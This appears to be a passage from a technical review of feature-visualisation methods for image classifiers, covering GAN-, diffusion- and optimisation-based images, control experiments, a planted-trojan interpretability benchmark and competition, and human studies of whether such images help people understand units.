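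These comparisons work for class scores because every ImageNet classifier has the same classes. But a penultimate unit in one network doesn't correspond to the unit with the same number in another. One solution is to use real photographs to fit a regression that predicts the unit's activation from the second classifier's feature vector, and then apply it to the generated images. If the regression predicts poorly on new photographs, the second classifier may not represent the feature, and the test can't show whether the generated images contain it.

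Agreement between classifiers is not conclusive either, because some hidden patterns work on several networks. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made ImageNet pictures without a generator, by gradient ascent on the class scores of a robust classifier. Their Inception Score was 259, higher than BigGAN's 233, but their Fréchet Inception Distance was much worse, at 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can also raise the confidence of a network that was not used to make them. It is therefore better to check images with several classifiers of different architectures than with one that is similar to the target.

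### Keeping hidden patterns out of the image

The simplest preventive measure during generation is to shift, crop and blur the image at random before passing it to the classifier, as pixel-based searches have long done with jitter. A pattern then has to work under many slightly different conditions to lower the loss.

Studying a robust classifier avoids much of the problem. Santurkar and colleagues edited a marked region of a photograph to increase individual activations of such a network, and visible features such as grass or sky appeared there. But this method explains the robust classifier, which may have learned different features from the ordinary classifier someone wants to understand.

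Väth and colleagues used only the gradient from the robust classifier, but this compromise can still produce visible changes that don't reflect what the studied classifier has learned. The last row of their table gives results for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Other classifiers still put 14% to 23% of its edited images in the new class. Without the robust classifier's gradient, almost none ended up there, so the visible changes came from the robust classifier. Anyone using this method should repeat the procedure with a random network to see how much of the feature still appears.

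*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) instead passes the image through a diffusion model before the classifier receives it, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. The diffusion model filters out faint patterns, so the search has to make larger, more meaningful changes. However, the diffusion model has its own biases and could remove an unusual feature or make it look more ordinary.

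Even with these remedies, the activation does not measure how recognisable an image is. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognisability in DGN-AM's images, so the two need separate checks.

### Control experiments for DGN-AM

An image can activate a unit without showing a visible cause. It can also look convincing but show what the generator tends to produce instead of the unit's feature. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this second problem using cut-up, recoloured and blurred photographs.

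They trained three classifiers with CaffeNet's architecture, one for each alteration. Each had the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus 1,000 altered ones. The cut-up photographs had their quarters put back in random order, and the recoloured ones had their colour channels swapped.

The images for the altered classes showed the alterations, while the images for the ordinary classes often had whole objects, natural colours and sharp detail. Within each classifier, both groups of classes used the same generator and search method, so the difference must come from what the class units had learned.

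A second experiment examined classes for which DGN-AM produced patches of fur or part of a bus instead of a typical view of the whole subject. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), moved the typical photographs of each into a new class, and trained a classifier on the resulting 1,005 classes. Images for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. Images for the original classes, which kept the remaining photographs, resembled the earlier failures.

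The generator could therefore draw these objects properly when a unit had learned the typical view. Typical photographs made up 2% of the original school bus class and 18% of the cup class, and the other three classes fell in between. In five classes that DGN-AM drew well, the share ranged from 19% for joysticks to 49% for bramblings. Cups and joysticks differ by one percentage point, so the share of typical photographs cannot fully explain why DGN-AM drew some classes better than others.

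Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generated images were memorised training images, and found no evidence of copying. For each generated image, they found the closest training photograph of the same class, first by comparing pixels and then by comparing activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers.

In another comparison, two classifiers trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet reached validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for the normal one. The images generated for them were worse but still recognisable. This comparison is harder to interpret because the poorly trained classifiers may still have learned recognisable features, or the generator may have supplied some of what they lacked.

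These experiments make it very unlikely that DGN-AM's images show only the generator's habits. They leave several things untested:

- The main controls used class units, for which the training photographs supply a known answer. A penultimate unit has no such answer, and its image could be misleading in ways that these controls would not reveal.
- The alterations affected the whole picture. A generator that faithfully reproduces swapped colours could still add grass to every lawn mower.
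- The search for copies compared whole images, so it could miss a background or an object part taken from one photograph and combined with others.
- Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how many other units changed.

A more direct test of where the grass comes from would be to train two classifiers on images of the same mowers, one with the mowers on lawns and the other with them pasted onto concrete. If the same generator still produced grass for the second classifier, the grass would have to come mainly from the generator.

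### The lawn mower example

In the invented example, the user raised unit 2 from 0.5 in the original photograph's feature vector to 1.9 in the edited vector. To run most of the checks, the user makes 100 images from the edited vector and 100 controls from the original vector, using the same noise samples for both.

| Measurement | Controls | Edited images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of unit 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 standard deviations |
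| Median of unit 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Images with visible grass | 30 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 51 percentage points |
| Median of unit 2 with the grass masked | not measured | 0.6 | |

The edit clearly increased the activation of its target, unit 2. The activation rose by 1.2, compared with the 1.4 requested, and stayed within the natural range, whose 99th percentile is 1.9. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the usual spread, the AUC is about 0.98 for unit 2 and 0.70 for unit 1.

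Specificity is good but not perfect. With 100 images in each group, chance would rarely move any one unit by more than about 0.35 standard deviations, so the rise in unit 1 is probably real. Unit 2, with a weight of 1.2, adds about 1.44 to the "lawn mower" score, and unit 1, with a weight of 0.6, adds about 0.36. If the other two units stay the same, the score rises by 1.80 in total, slightly more than the 1.68 requested, so someone who checked only the class score would not notice that unit 2 fell short.

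Grass appears much more often after the edit, with an increase of about 39 to 63 percentage points (95% confidence interval, treating the two groups as independent). The generator could be adding grass only because it learned that photographs with a high unit 2 tend to contain lawns. Masking the grass gives better evidence that unit 2 responds to it, because this removes 1.1 of the 1.2 by which the unit had risen. Masking a fence that the generator had added only because of such a correlation would leave the unit nearly unchanged.

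The results suggest that unit 2's high activation in these generated images depends on the regions with grass, but they do not show that the unit detects grass. It might respond to any green texture, or to the edge where a machine meets a lawn. The masked pixels might also contain a hidden pattern that activates the unit, and the example includes no results for blur, crops or a second classifier. Replacing the generated grass with grass from a real photograph would test for a hidden pattern directly. If visible grass is enough, unit 2's activation should stay high.

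Two more checks need only the existing images. Thirty of the controls contain grass, and unit 2's activation should be higher in those than in the other 70. Nineteen of the edited images have no visible grass, and if unit 2's activation is also near 1.7 in these, something else must be activating it.

The remaining check uses real photographs of mowers on concrete and of lawns without mowers. If unit 2's activation is low for the first group and high for the second, that is evidence, independent of the generator, that the unit responds to lawns. Separately, the share of mowers on concrete that the classifier still labels correctly shows how much it needs the grass to recognise a mower.

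## Testing whether people learn the right thing from the images

In the lawn mower example, the measurements confirmed that the edited images activate unit 2, but a viewer still has to work out why. One person may conclude that the unit detects mowers, and another that it detects grass. Both ideas fit the images, but they lead to opposite predictions for a photograph of an empty lawn. An image explains a feature only if people who see it can name the feature correctly and predict how the classifier will respond to other pictures.

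Naming is hard to score because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary unit. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this problem by planting faults in a classifier.

### A benchmark with known faults

The classifier is a ResNet-50 with 12 trojans. Each trojan is a planted fault that makes the classifier output a particular wrong class when a trigger appears in the picture. For example, a fork makes it label the picture "cicada". There are three kinds of trigger.

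| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (a small picture inserted into the image) | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style (the whole image takes on a texture) | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature (an object already in the photograph) | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Four of the patch and style triggers each work only in photographs of one class. The strawberry trigger, for instance, makes the classifier label a red wolf as a goose.

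Synthesised images should be especially useful for finding a trigger, because photographs that lack the trigger cannot reveal it. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods, seven existing and two new. For each trigger, they used every method to generate 100 images aimed at the wrong class and kept the ten with the lowest loss. Participants saw these ten and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 judged each method, and the remaining 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

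### Two ways to make the images with a GAN

The best single method came from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. It searches for a patch that makes a classifier choose a target class t when someone pastes the patch into a photograph. BigGAN's generator draws the patch, and the search adjusts δ, a change to the activations inside the generator. The loss is

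L(δ) = E[−log p_t(A) + R]

where A is the photograph with the patch in it and p_t(A) is the probability that the classifier gives to class t. The average E runs over many photographs, positions and random transformations, so the patch cannot depend on one particular background.

R keeps the patch readable for people:

R = λ₁ TV(A) + λ₂ L_real(P) + λ₃ H(P) + λ₄ log q_t(P)

P is the patch alone and TV is total variation. L_real is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real image. The last two terms use a second classifier's class probabilities for the patch. H is their entropy, which is low when one class has most of the probability, and q_t is the probability of class t.

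The last term penalizes patches that look like the target. If q_t falls from 0.5 to 0.01, log q_t falls from −0.69 to −4.61, which lowers the loss. Without this term, a search for what makes the classifier output "fly" might return something that looks like a fly, and the viewer would learn nothing unexpected. The search always uses the total variation term, while the other three are optional.

To check that such patches work because of what people see in them, Casper and colleagues used their interpretations of the patches to predict how real objects would affect the classifier. Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The classifier's probability for "bee" had been 55%, and with the traffic light added, its probability for "fly" was 97%. The result is striking, but they displayed only the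 six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object worked best.

They also printed ten patches and photographed each next to nine objects. The mean probability of the target class was 0.31, more than half of what the patches achieved digitally. Printing and photographing destroy most faint pixel patterns, so much of these patches' effect probably comes from something visible. However, the ten were the most effective of 100.

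Each search produces one patch. In the 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant that fine-tunes the generator instead, so that it produces a whole range of effective patches. In the same notation, the training adjusts the generator's weights θ:

L(θ) = E[−log p_t(x with G_θ(z) inserted) + R]

The average now also runs over the latent codes z. After training, each new patch takes one pass through the generator, so it is easy to produce hundreds and keep the best.

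The second new method, SNAFUE, starts with patches from the latent search and looks through 265,457 real pictures for those with similar penultimate-layer activations. It tests the 300 most similar in photographs and shows people the ten that work best. Viewers see no generated images, although a GAN guided the search.

All of these methods target a class rather than a unit. Replacing −log p_t(A) with the negative activation of a chosen unit would adapt the loss for feature visualisation. Casper and colleagues suggest this use but leave it for later work.

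### How often people named the trigger

The table gives the share of participants who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four triggers of each kind and over all 12. "CPPN" and "Fourier" are two ways of representing the image during a search without a GAN. A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the Fourier version builds the image by adding up waves. TABOR is an earlier method for reconstructing triggers.

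| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| GAN, changed latents | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| GAN, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Class score, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patch optimised in pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Penultimate units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
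| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Class score, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Penultimate units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

The three methods that use BigGAN lead the single methods, though none reaches 50%. The fairest way to judge what the generator adds is to compare its patches with those optimised in pixels, which also have to work when pasted into photographs. Participants did about equally well with the two on patch triggers (51% and 48%), but much better with the generator's patches on natural features (80% against 25%). A generator trained on photographs is good at drawing things like sandwiches, but it helps less with a green star, which 73% of participants recognised from the CPPN images of the class score, compared with 37% and 16% for the two GAN methods.

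Results differed greatly between triggers, which the averages don't show. For the fork, 98% of participants chose correctly after seeing images made by changing the latents, but only 1% did so with the fine-tuned generator. That is far worse than guessing, so those images led people to a wrong answer. For the strawberry, the fine-tuned generator did better, with 69% choosing correctly compared with 10% for the changed latents. A user could not detect this problem from the loss, since all the images shown were among the best by that measure.

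These differences also make the ranking uncertain. With 100 participants per method, the standard error for one trigger is at most five percentage points. But if the 12 triggers are treated as a sample of many possible triggers, the standard error of the top method's average is about 11 points. Its lead over the next few methods could therefore be due to the choice of triggers.

The images of penultimate units did poorly, which matters for anyone who wants to explain a classifier unit by unit. Casper and colleagues doubled each unit's activation on validation images and chose the ten units that raised the target class score most. They suggest that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that many of the chosen units show features unrelated to it. The selection method may also have contributed. Doubling a unit's activation adds its weight times its activation to the score,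 so the method favours units that are active on ordinary photographs and would rarely choose one that responds only to smiley emojis.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a method look better than it is. TABOR's images for the style triggers looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of participants picked the right answer for the jellybeans trigger. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like the correct option than like the others.

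Finding an unplanned fault may be harder than this task. Classifiers tend to learn planted faults as unusually strong associations, every method here targeted a wrong class that was known in advance, and people chose from a list of eight options. Someone examining an ordinary classifier usually has none of these advantages.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 for the best entry that beat 49%, the result for all nine methods together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entry by Yun and co-workers set a record with an improved version of the fine-tuned generator.

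The loss rewards patches that make the classifier choose the target class and penalises patches that resemble that class. Yun and co-workers also compared the faulty classifier with a normal one, and used the confusions that only the faulty one made to choose which patches to keep. For example, if a fork triggers "cicada", the faulty classifier may confuse classes that look like forks with cicadas, while a normal classifier would not.

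The second-place entry used a diffusion model to refine its images and added text descriptions. Casper and colleagues considered its images the most realistic in the competition, although the winning entry helped people more.

A second challenge was closer to real debugging. The classifier had four more natural-feature trojans that the organisers had kept secret, and entrants had to name their triggers without a list of options.

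| Hidden trigger | Wrong class | Correct guesses out of five entries |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 |

Yun and co-workers named all four, and so did Nicolson, whose method uses no generated images. It takes a list of concepts in words and measures how sensitive each class score is to them. Both entries compared the faulty classifier with a normal one. This helps in the competition, but a classifier that learned from its training photographs to rely on grass has no fault-free copy to compare it with.

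The entry that used SNAFUE wrongly guessed "boxing gloves" as the trigger for "punching bag". Boxing gloves may well raise the "punching bag" score in any classifier, because they often appear near punching bags. Images of what raises a class score show ordinary associations as well as faults, and the viewer has to tell them apart.

Tagade and Rumbelow's entry came last of the four that crowd workers judged, but the two researchers identified three of the hidden triggers themselves. Their images came from a pixel-based search with a deliberately weak image prior. The two results are not directly comparable because the hidden triggers were all natural features, one of the easier kinds. Still, the results suggest that researchers who know a method well may get more from its images than other people can.

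Across the benchmark and the competition, people identified every patch and natural-feature trigger using at least some of the methods. Style triggers remained very difficult to identify. This may be a weakness of the methods, or people may struggle to recognise and choose a texture even when the images contain it.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In a second type of study, people predict a unit's activation. This needs no planted faults because the classifier's measured activation is the correct answer. Three such studies have compared synthetic images with real photographs. They made the synthetic images by pixel-based optimisation rather than with a GAN, so their results are only indirect evidence about GAN images. The "units" they tested were mostly whole channels in earlier layers, not units in the penultimate layer.

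Borowski's study ran two laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. For each channel of Inception-V1, participants saw examples that activated it strongly and others that activated it very little. They then decided which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time with real examples, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to 50% without examples. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with real examples.

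The advantage of real photographs held for both experts and beginners, and for channels chosen because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret. When people saw one example instead of nine, and no weakly activating images, accuracy fell to 73% for real photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Anyone presenting GAN images should therefore show several, along with images that barely activate the feature.

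Real photographs might have an unfair advantage in this task because the test pictures are also photographs, but the task is still useful because people mostly want to know how a classifier behaves on photographs. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. For example, if the choice for unit 2 is between a mower on a lawn and a teapot, people will choose correctly whether they think the unit detects mowers or grass.

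Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that can distinguish between such ideas. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different region. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should expect a square over the eyes to reduce the activation more than one over the ears.

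The results, from 50 crowd workers in each group, give little support to supporters' argument that synthetic images isolate what causes an activation. Images that isolate the cause should do well on this test.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important region | 66–67% |

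The synthetic images raised accuracy by about eight percentage points compared with no examples, but they were not clearly better than the other types of example. The two lead researchers also took the test and reached similar accuracy with every type. Without examples, people reached 60% accuracy by guessing from the test pictures alone, perhaps by assuming that the main object matters. A study of GAN images also needs a control group that sees no examples, to separate the effect of the images from what people could already guess.

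*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest study. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, using a task like Borowski's. With real examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and synthetic images helped less wherever the study compared the two. Networks from the previous few years were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), which was almost a decade old. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs had less extreme activations.

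One of the nine networks was a robust ResNet-50. Its synthetic images helped people substantially more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the idea that robust classifiers produce more readable images. Real photographs still helped far more. In the other networks, part of the gap between synthetic images and photographs may come from the optimisation method, which its developers had refined mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the number of steps and the variety of images for each network, but could not revisit all the method's other choices.

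GAN images could help people more or less than these pixel-based ones. Some of Borowski's participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and more natural pictures should be easier. However, an object's usual surroundings may mislead people in GAN images, as they do in photographs. StylEx's user study shows that people can recognise a property that a GAN changes, but this is easier than predicting a unit's activation.

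In a direct test for the lawn mower example, one group would see the edited GAN images and their controls, another would see real photographs with high and low activations, and a third would see no images. Everyone would then choose which activates unit 2 more, a mower on concrete or an empty lawn. If unit 2 responds to grass, only people who have understood this should reliably choose the lawn.

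### When the images can mislead

All these tests assume that the synthetic images reflect how the classifier treats ordinary pictures. Geirhos and colleagues showed with their modified ResNet-50 that someone who controls a classifier can make its feature visualisations misleading without lowering its accuracy on photographs.

If a classifier's developer may have something to hide, appealing images are therefore weak evidence about the classifier. Agreement among viewers doesn't help, since they would all be looking at the same misleading images. Predictions about real photographs are a better safeguard, because the classifier has to process them normally to keep its accuracy. A GAN might make such tampering harder by restricting the search to natural-looking images, but this would have to be tested against an altered classifier.

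### Replacing the participants with a program

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automated substitutes. In the trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People did better and were more consistent. Many of the images were clear enough for almost every participant, so CLIP's poor results are weak evidence about the quality of the images.

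Zimmermann and colleagues published their 130,000 responses partly so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against human answers. A measure for GAN images would need to predict which units people understand from those images, but the published responses cover only photographs and pixel-based images.

Some methods from 2026 test a written description of a unit instead of a person's understanding. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this with generated images, and *LINE* does it with edited photographs. The same checks would work on a description that a person writes after looking at GAN images. If several people write "grass" for unit 2 and grass in new photographs activates the unit, they have learned something true from the images. If they write "lawn mower", the check would reveal the mistake as long as the new photographs include mowers without grass.

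## Choosing between a GAN, a diffusion model and direct optimisation

Several recent methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, and others optimise the image directly, without a generator. These methods differ in how much computation they need, which kinds of feature they can show and how much they add to the image beyond the chosen feature.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to a photograph. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, which can take hundreds of steps. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also receives a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that influence every step.

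Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for a prompt whose images activate a chosen unit:

t* = arg max E[a(G(z, t))]

Here t is the prompt, z is the starting noise, G is the diffusion model and E is the average over z. For a class, the search minimises −log p_c instead. It draws new noise at every step, so the prompt has to work for many images. Part of the prompt is "soft", made of numbers that need not match any word. The user can fix the rest, for example to "A texture of". To limit the computation needed for backpropagation, the method uses a diffusion model that takes fewer than ten steps per image.

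On CaffeNet, Pennisi and colleagues compared images from their method, DiffExplainer, with those from DGN-AM. For the class "bee", DGN-AM produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers without a bee. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer produced the US flag. They argue that a search in a GAN can only return what the GAN learned to generate, which can hide such biases. The flowers suggest a bias worth testing, but the comparison was visual, so it does not show that flowers activate "bee" more strongly than bees do.

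They also made images for the top five penultimate-layer units of each of 90 classes, using the robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet. They then used a segmentation model to find the class object in ten images per unit, and counted the unit as spurious if the object filled too little of the picture. For animals and other living things, the results agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time in classes where all five units had the same label. In classes with both core and spurious units, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

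Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, but their objective offers another explanation. For these units, they minimised

E[−log p_c − a]

so every image also had to look like class c to the classifier. If the class term dominates, all five units of a class get similar images and the same verdict. That would produce high agreement when the five labels match and chance agreement when they don't. For the lawn mower example, it would mean that an image of unit 2 could contain a mower only because the objective asked for one.

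### DEXTER: prompts made of real words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model, BERT, fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. The search adjusts a vector placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT fills in. The loss is −a for a hidden unit with activation a, and −log p_c for a class c to which the classifier assigns probability p_c.

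The gradient that reaches this vector through the diffusion model is very weak, so a second loss was added. It keeps BERT's weights fixed and adjusts the same vector to make BERT more likely to fill each blank with the word that has the best average result so far. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on 30 classes with the robust ResNet-50, counting how many of 100 images per class the classifier assigned to the target.

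| Prompt | Classes with spurious top units | Classes with core top units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% | 65% |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's images | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| DEXTER, one word | 34% | 54% | 44% |
| DEXTER, several words | 63% | 88% | 75% |
| DEXTER, several words, without the second loss | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Most of the gain over the class name comes from classes with spurious features, where the name alone leaves out what the classifier relies on. DEXTER also did well on a test with a known answer, the Waterbirds dataset, in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. For a classifier trained on this dataset, the words it found described backgrounds rather than birds: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds.

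There is less evidence for penultimate units. Carnemolla and colleagues used one-word prompts, the weaker version in the table, and did not report how strongly the images activated the units. They had 100 crowd workers compare each image with the region of a photograph that activates the unit. The workers more often said that DEXTER's images shared a concept or context with the region, and that DiffExplainer's images shared its shape, colour or texture.

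### Guiding the denoising directly

A neuron's activation can also guide a diffusion model's image generation directly. *DiG-IN* (2023) takes this approach on the grounds that finding a prompt for an unknown neuron is as hard as explaining the neuron.

Zhou and colleagues do this with EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling). It aims to sample from the diffusion model's own distribution p, with each image weighted by exp(β a(x)). The distribution they derived for a perfect generator uses the same weighting but applies it to the distribution of natural images.

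Each denoising step has three parts:

1. Predict the finished image x̂ from the current noisy one.
2. Remove some noise, as the diffusion model normally would.
3. Move the noisy image a small distance along the gradient of β a(x̂), which raises the activation of the predicted image.

This is an approximation because exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, and computing that correction requires training another network for each feature.

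Zhou and colleagues tested three methods on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, rather than on a classifier. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on one of DINOv3's middle layers. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations on 100 random features. Four people who did not know which method had made the images then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. QualiCLIP is an automatic score for image quality.

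| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | Mean rating (1–4) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 96 |

The ratings here are averages over all four raters. The paper's main table gives slightly different values, which match the averages for the first three raters only. The raters also disagreed a good deal. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. A clear concept may still be the wrong one, since the correct concept for these features is unknown.

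Changing the guidance strength β shows how a feature behaves at several levels, including behaviour that the strongest images alone would miss. For one feature, weak guidance produced green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and strong guidance produced a tennis ball.

EnergyDPS did much worse on single neurons than on sparse-autoencoder features. In a pilot test with a language model as the rater, 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. A better generator cannot make a unit with several meanings appear to have only one.

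### Whether a prompt loses information

Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt restricts the search too much. Let q* be the ideal distribution with average activation m, and let q be the images from any prompt that reaches at least m. They prove that

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*)

The left side measures how far the prompt's images are from the diffusion model's ordinary images. This distance exceeds the smallest possible distance by at least the gap between the prompt's images and the ideal ones.

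ResNet-50 has a unit that responds to lipsticks and wild boars. Suppose each makes up 1% of ordinary images, both activate the unit equally and nothing else does. The ideal set of images is half lipsticks and half boars, at a distance of log 50, or 3.91, from ordinary images. The prompt "lipstick" reaches the same activation but produces no boars, and its distance is log 100, or 4.61. The difference of 0.69 is the distance between a set of only lipsticks and the ideal set.

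The theorem holds for any restricted family of images, so it does not say how large the loss is for prompts. That needs experiments, and the results so far are mixed:

- DEXTER's results for classes show that words can be enough when the target has a name or a nameable background. Zhou and colleagues accept this.
- For one DINOv3 feature, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This is a clear failure, but Zhou and colleagues give a figure for that feature only.
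- DiffExplainer's soft prompts reached nearly the same activations as EnergyDPS on the 100 features. Going through a prompt therefore did not prevent high activation, although people found the images less clear.

The lower ratings may be due to the generator rather than the prompt, because DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet. Running both methods with the same diffusion model would separate the effect of the generator from that of the steering method.

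The loss may be smaller for a classifier's penultimate layer than for a middle layer of DINOv3, because units close to the class scores more often detect things with names. DEXTER's user study is consistent with some loss remaining, since its words conveyed concepts better than shapes and textures. The restriction to six ordinary words also helps, because they cannot carry a faint pixel pattern that fools the classifier. EnergyDPS follows the classifier's gradient, so its images need the usual checks for hidden patterns.

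### Conditioning a diffusion model on learned features

The closest counterpart to a feature-conditioned GAN is the representation-conditioned diffusion model, or RCDM, from *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), by Bordes and colleagues. It receives a noisy photograph x + ε and the photograph's feature vector h, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

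‖R(x + ε, h) − ε‖

where R is the diffusion network. After training, the user gives it one vector and several samples of starting noise, then compares the images. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the method in this way, training each model for 300,000 steps. It treats whatever all the samples share as information contained in the vector. This reading needs the same caution as with a feature-conditioned GAN.

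RCDM has no discriminator to balance against the generator, and its training needs only feature vectors, not gradients from the network under study. Bordes and colleagues used it on networks trained without labels, which learn from altered copies of the same photograph. The images showed that the main network's features still contained information about the alterations, though many researchers had believed otherwise. The features after the extra layers used in training appeared to have lost this information.

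These experiments visualise whole vectors. To show one unit, the user would have to edit a single coordinate, and the diffusion model might handle a vector unlike those it was trained on as badly as a GAN does.

### Optimising without a generator

MACO, or magnitude-constrained optimisation, is the main recent method that needs no generator. Fel and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It keeps the strengths r of the picture's waves fixed and searches only their phases φ (how they line up):

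x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), φ* = arg max a(x)

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and r holds the average strength of each wave in real photographs. Fixing r stops the search from adding the excess fine detail that appears as noise. The image can still look unnatural, because waves with realistic strengths but random phases look like clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* still used MACO in December 2025.

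MACO was the fastest of the three methods that Zhou and colleagues timed, and it reached the highest average activation. However, in their appendix they expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search over pixels, and they don't mention fixed wave strengths. Their results may therefore not represent the original method.

The other option is to change the classifier. Santurkar and colleagues searched pixels without a generator or a smoothness penalty, using a classifier trained to minimise

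E[max loss(x + δ, y)], over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct class and ε limits the size of the change. The training looks for the most damaging small change to each photograph and teaches the classifier to resist it. Faint patterns then have little effect on the activations, so a search has to make visible changes. To get varied images of a class, Santurkar and colleagues started from random blurry images with the same average and variation as that class's photographs.

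This training takes a lot of compute because every step includes a search for the worst change. It also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ordinary classifier. If the classifier is already robust, pixel search takes little compute, but a diffusion model may still give clearer images. Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 students how well images of units in the robust ResNet-50 resembled the highlighted parts of photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for photographs optimised in pixels.

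### What decides the choice

The table shows what each method requires for a new classifier.

| Method | Preparation | Work for each unit | Needed from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in a trained GAN | None | A search for each image | Gradients |
| Feature-conditioned GAN | Train a GAN | One pass for each image | Feature vectors, and gradients for a feature loss |
| Link to a StyleGAN | Fit a small network | One pass for each image | Feature vectors |
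| DiffExplainer or DEXTER | None | One search, then a few denoising steps for each image | Gradients |
| EnergyDPS | None | Many guided denoising steps for each image | Gradients |
| RCDM | Train a diffusion model | Many denoising steps for each image | Feature vectors |
| MACO | None | A search for each image | Gradients |
| Pixel search on a robust classifier | Train the classifier to be robust | A search for each image | Gradients |

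Most of these methods can't be used if the classifier returns only class scores. *UNBOX* (2026) still works because it repeatedly rewrites a prompt, generates an image from it with a diffusion model and keeps the words that raise the class score. But it can show only classes, because the classifier doesn't return the activations of hidden units.

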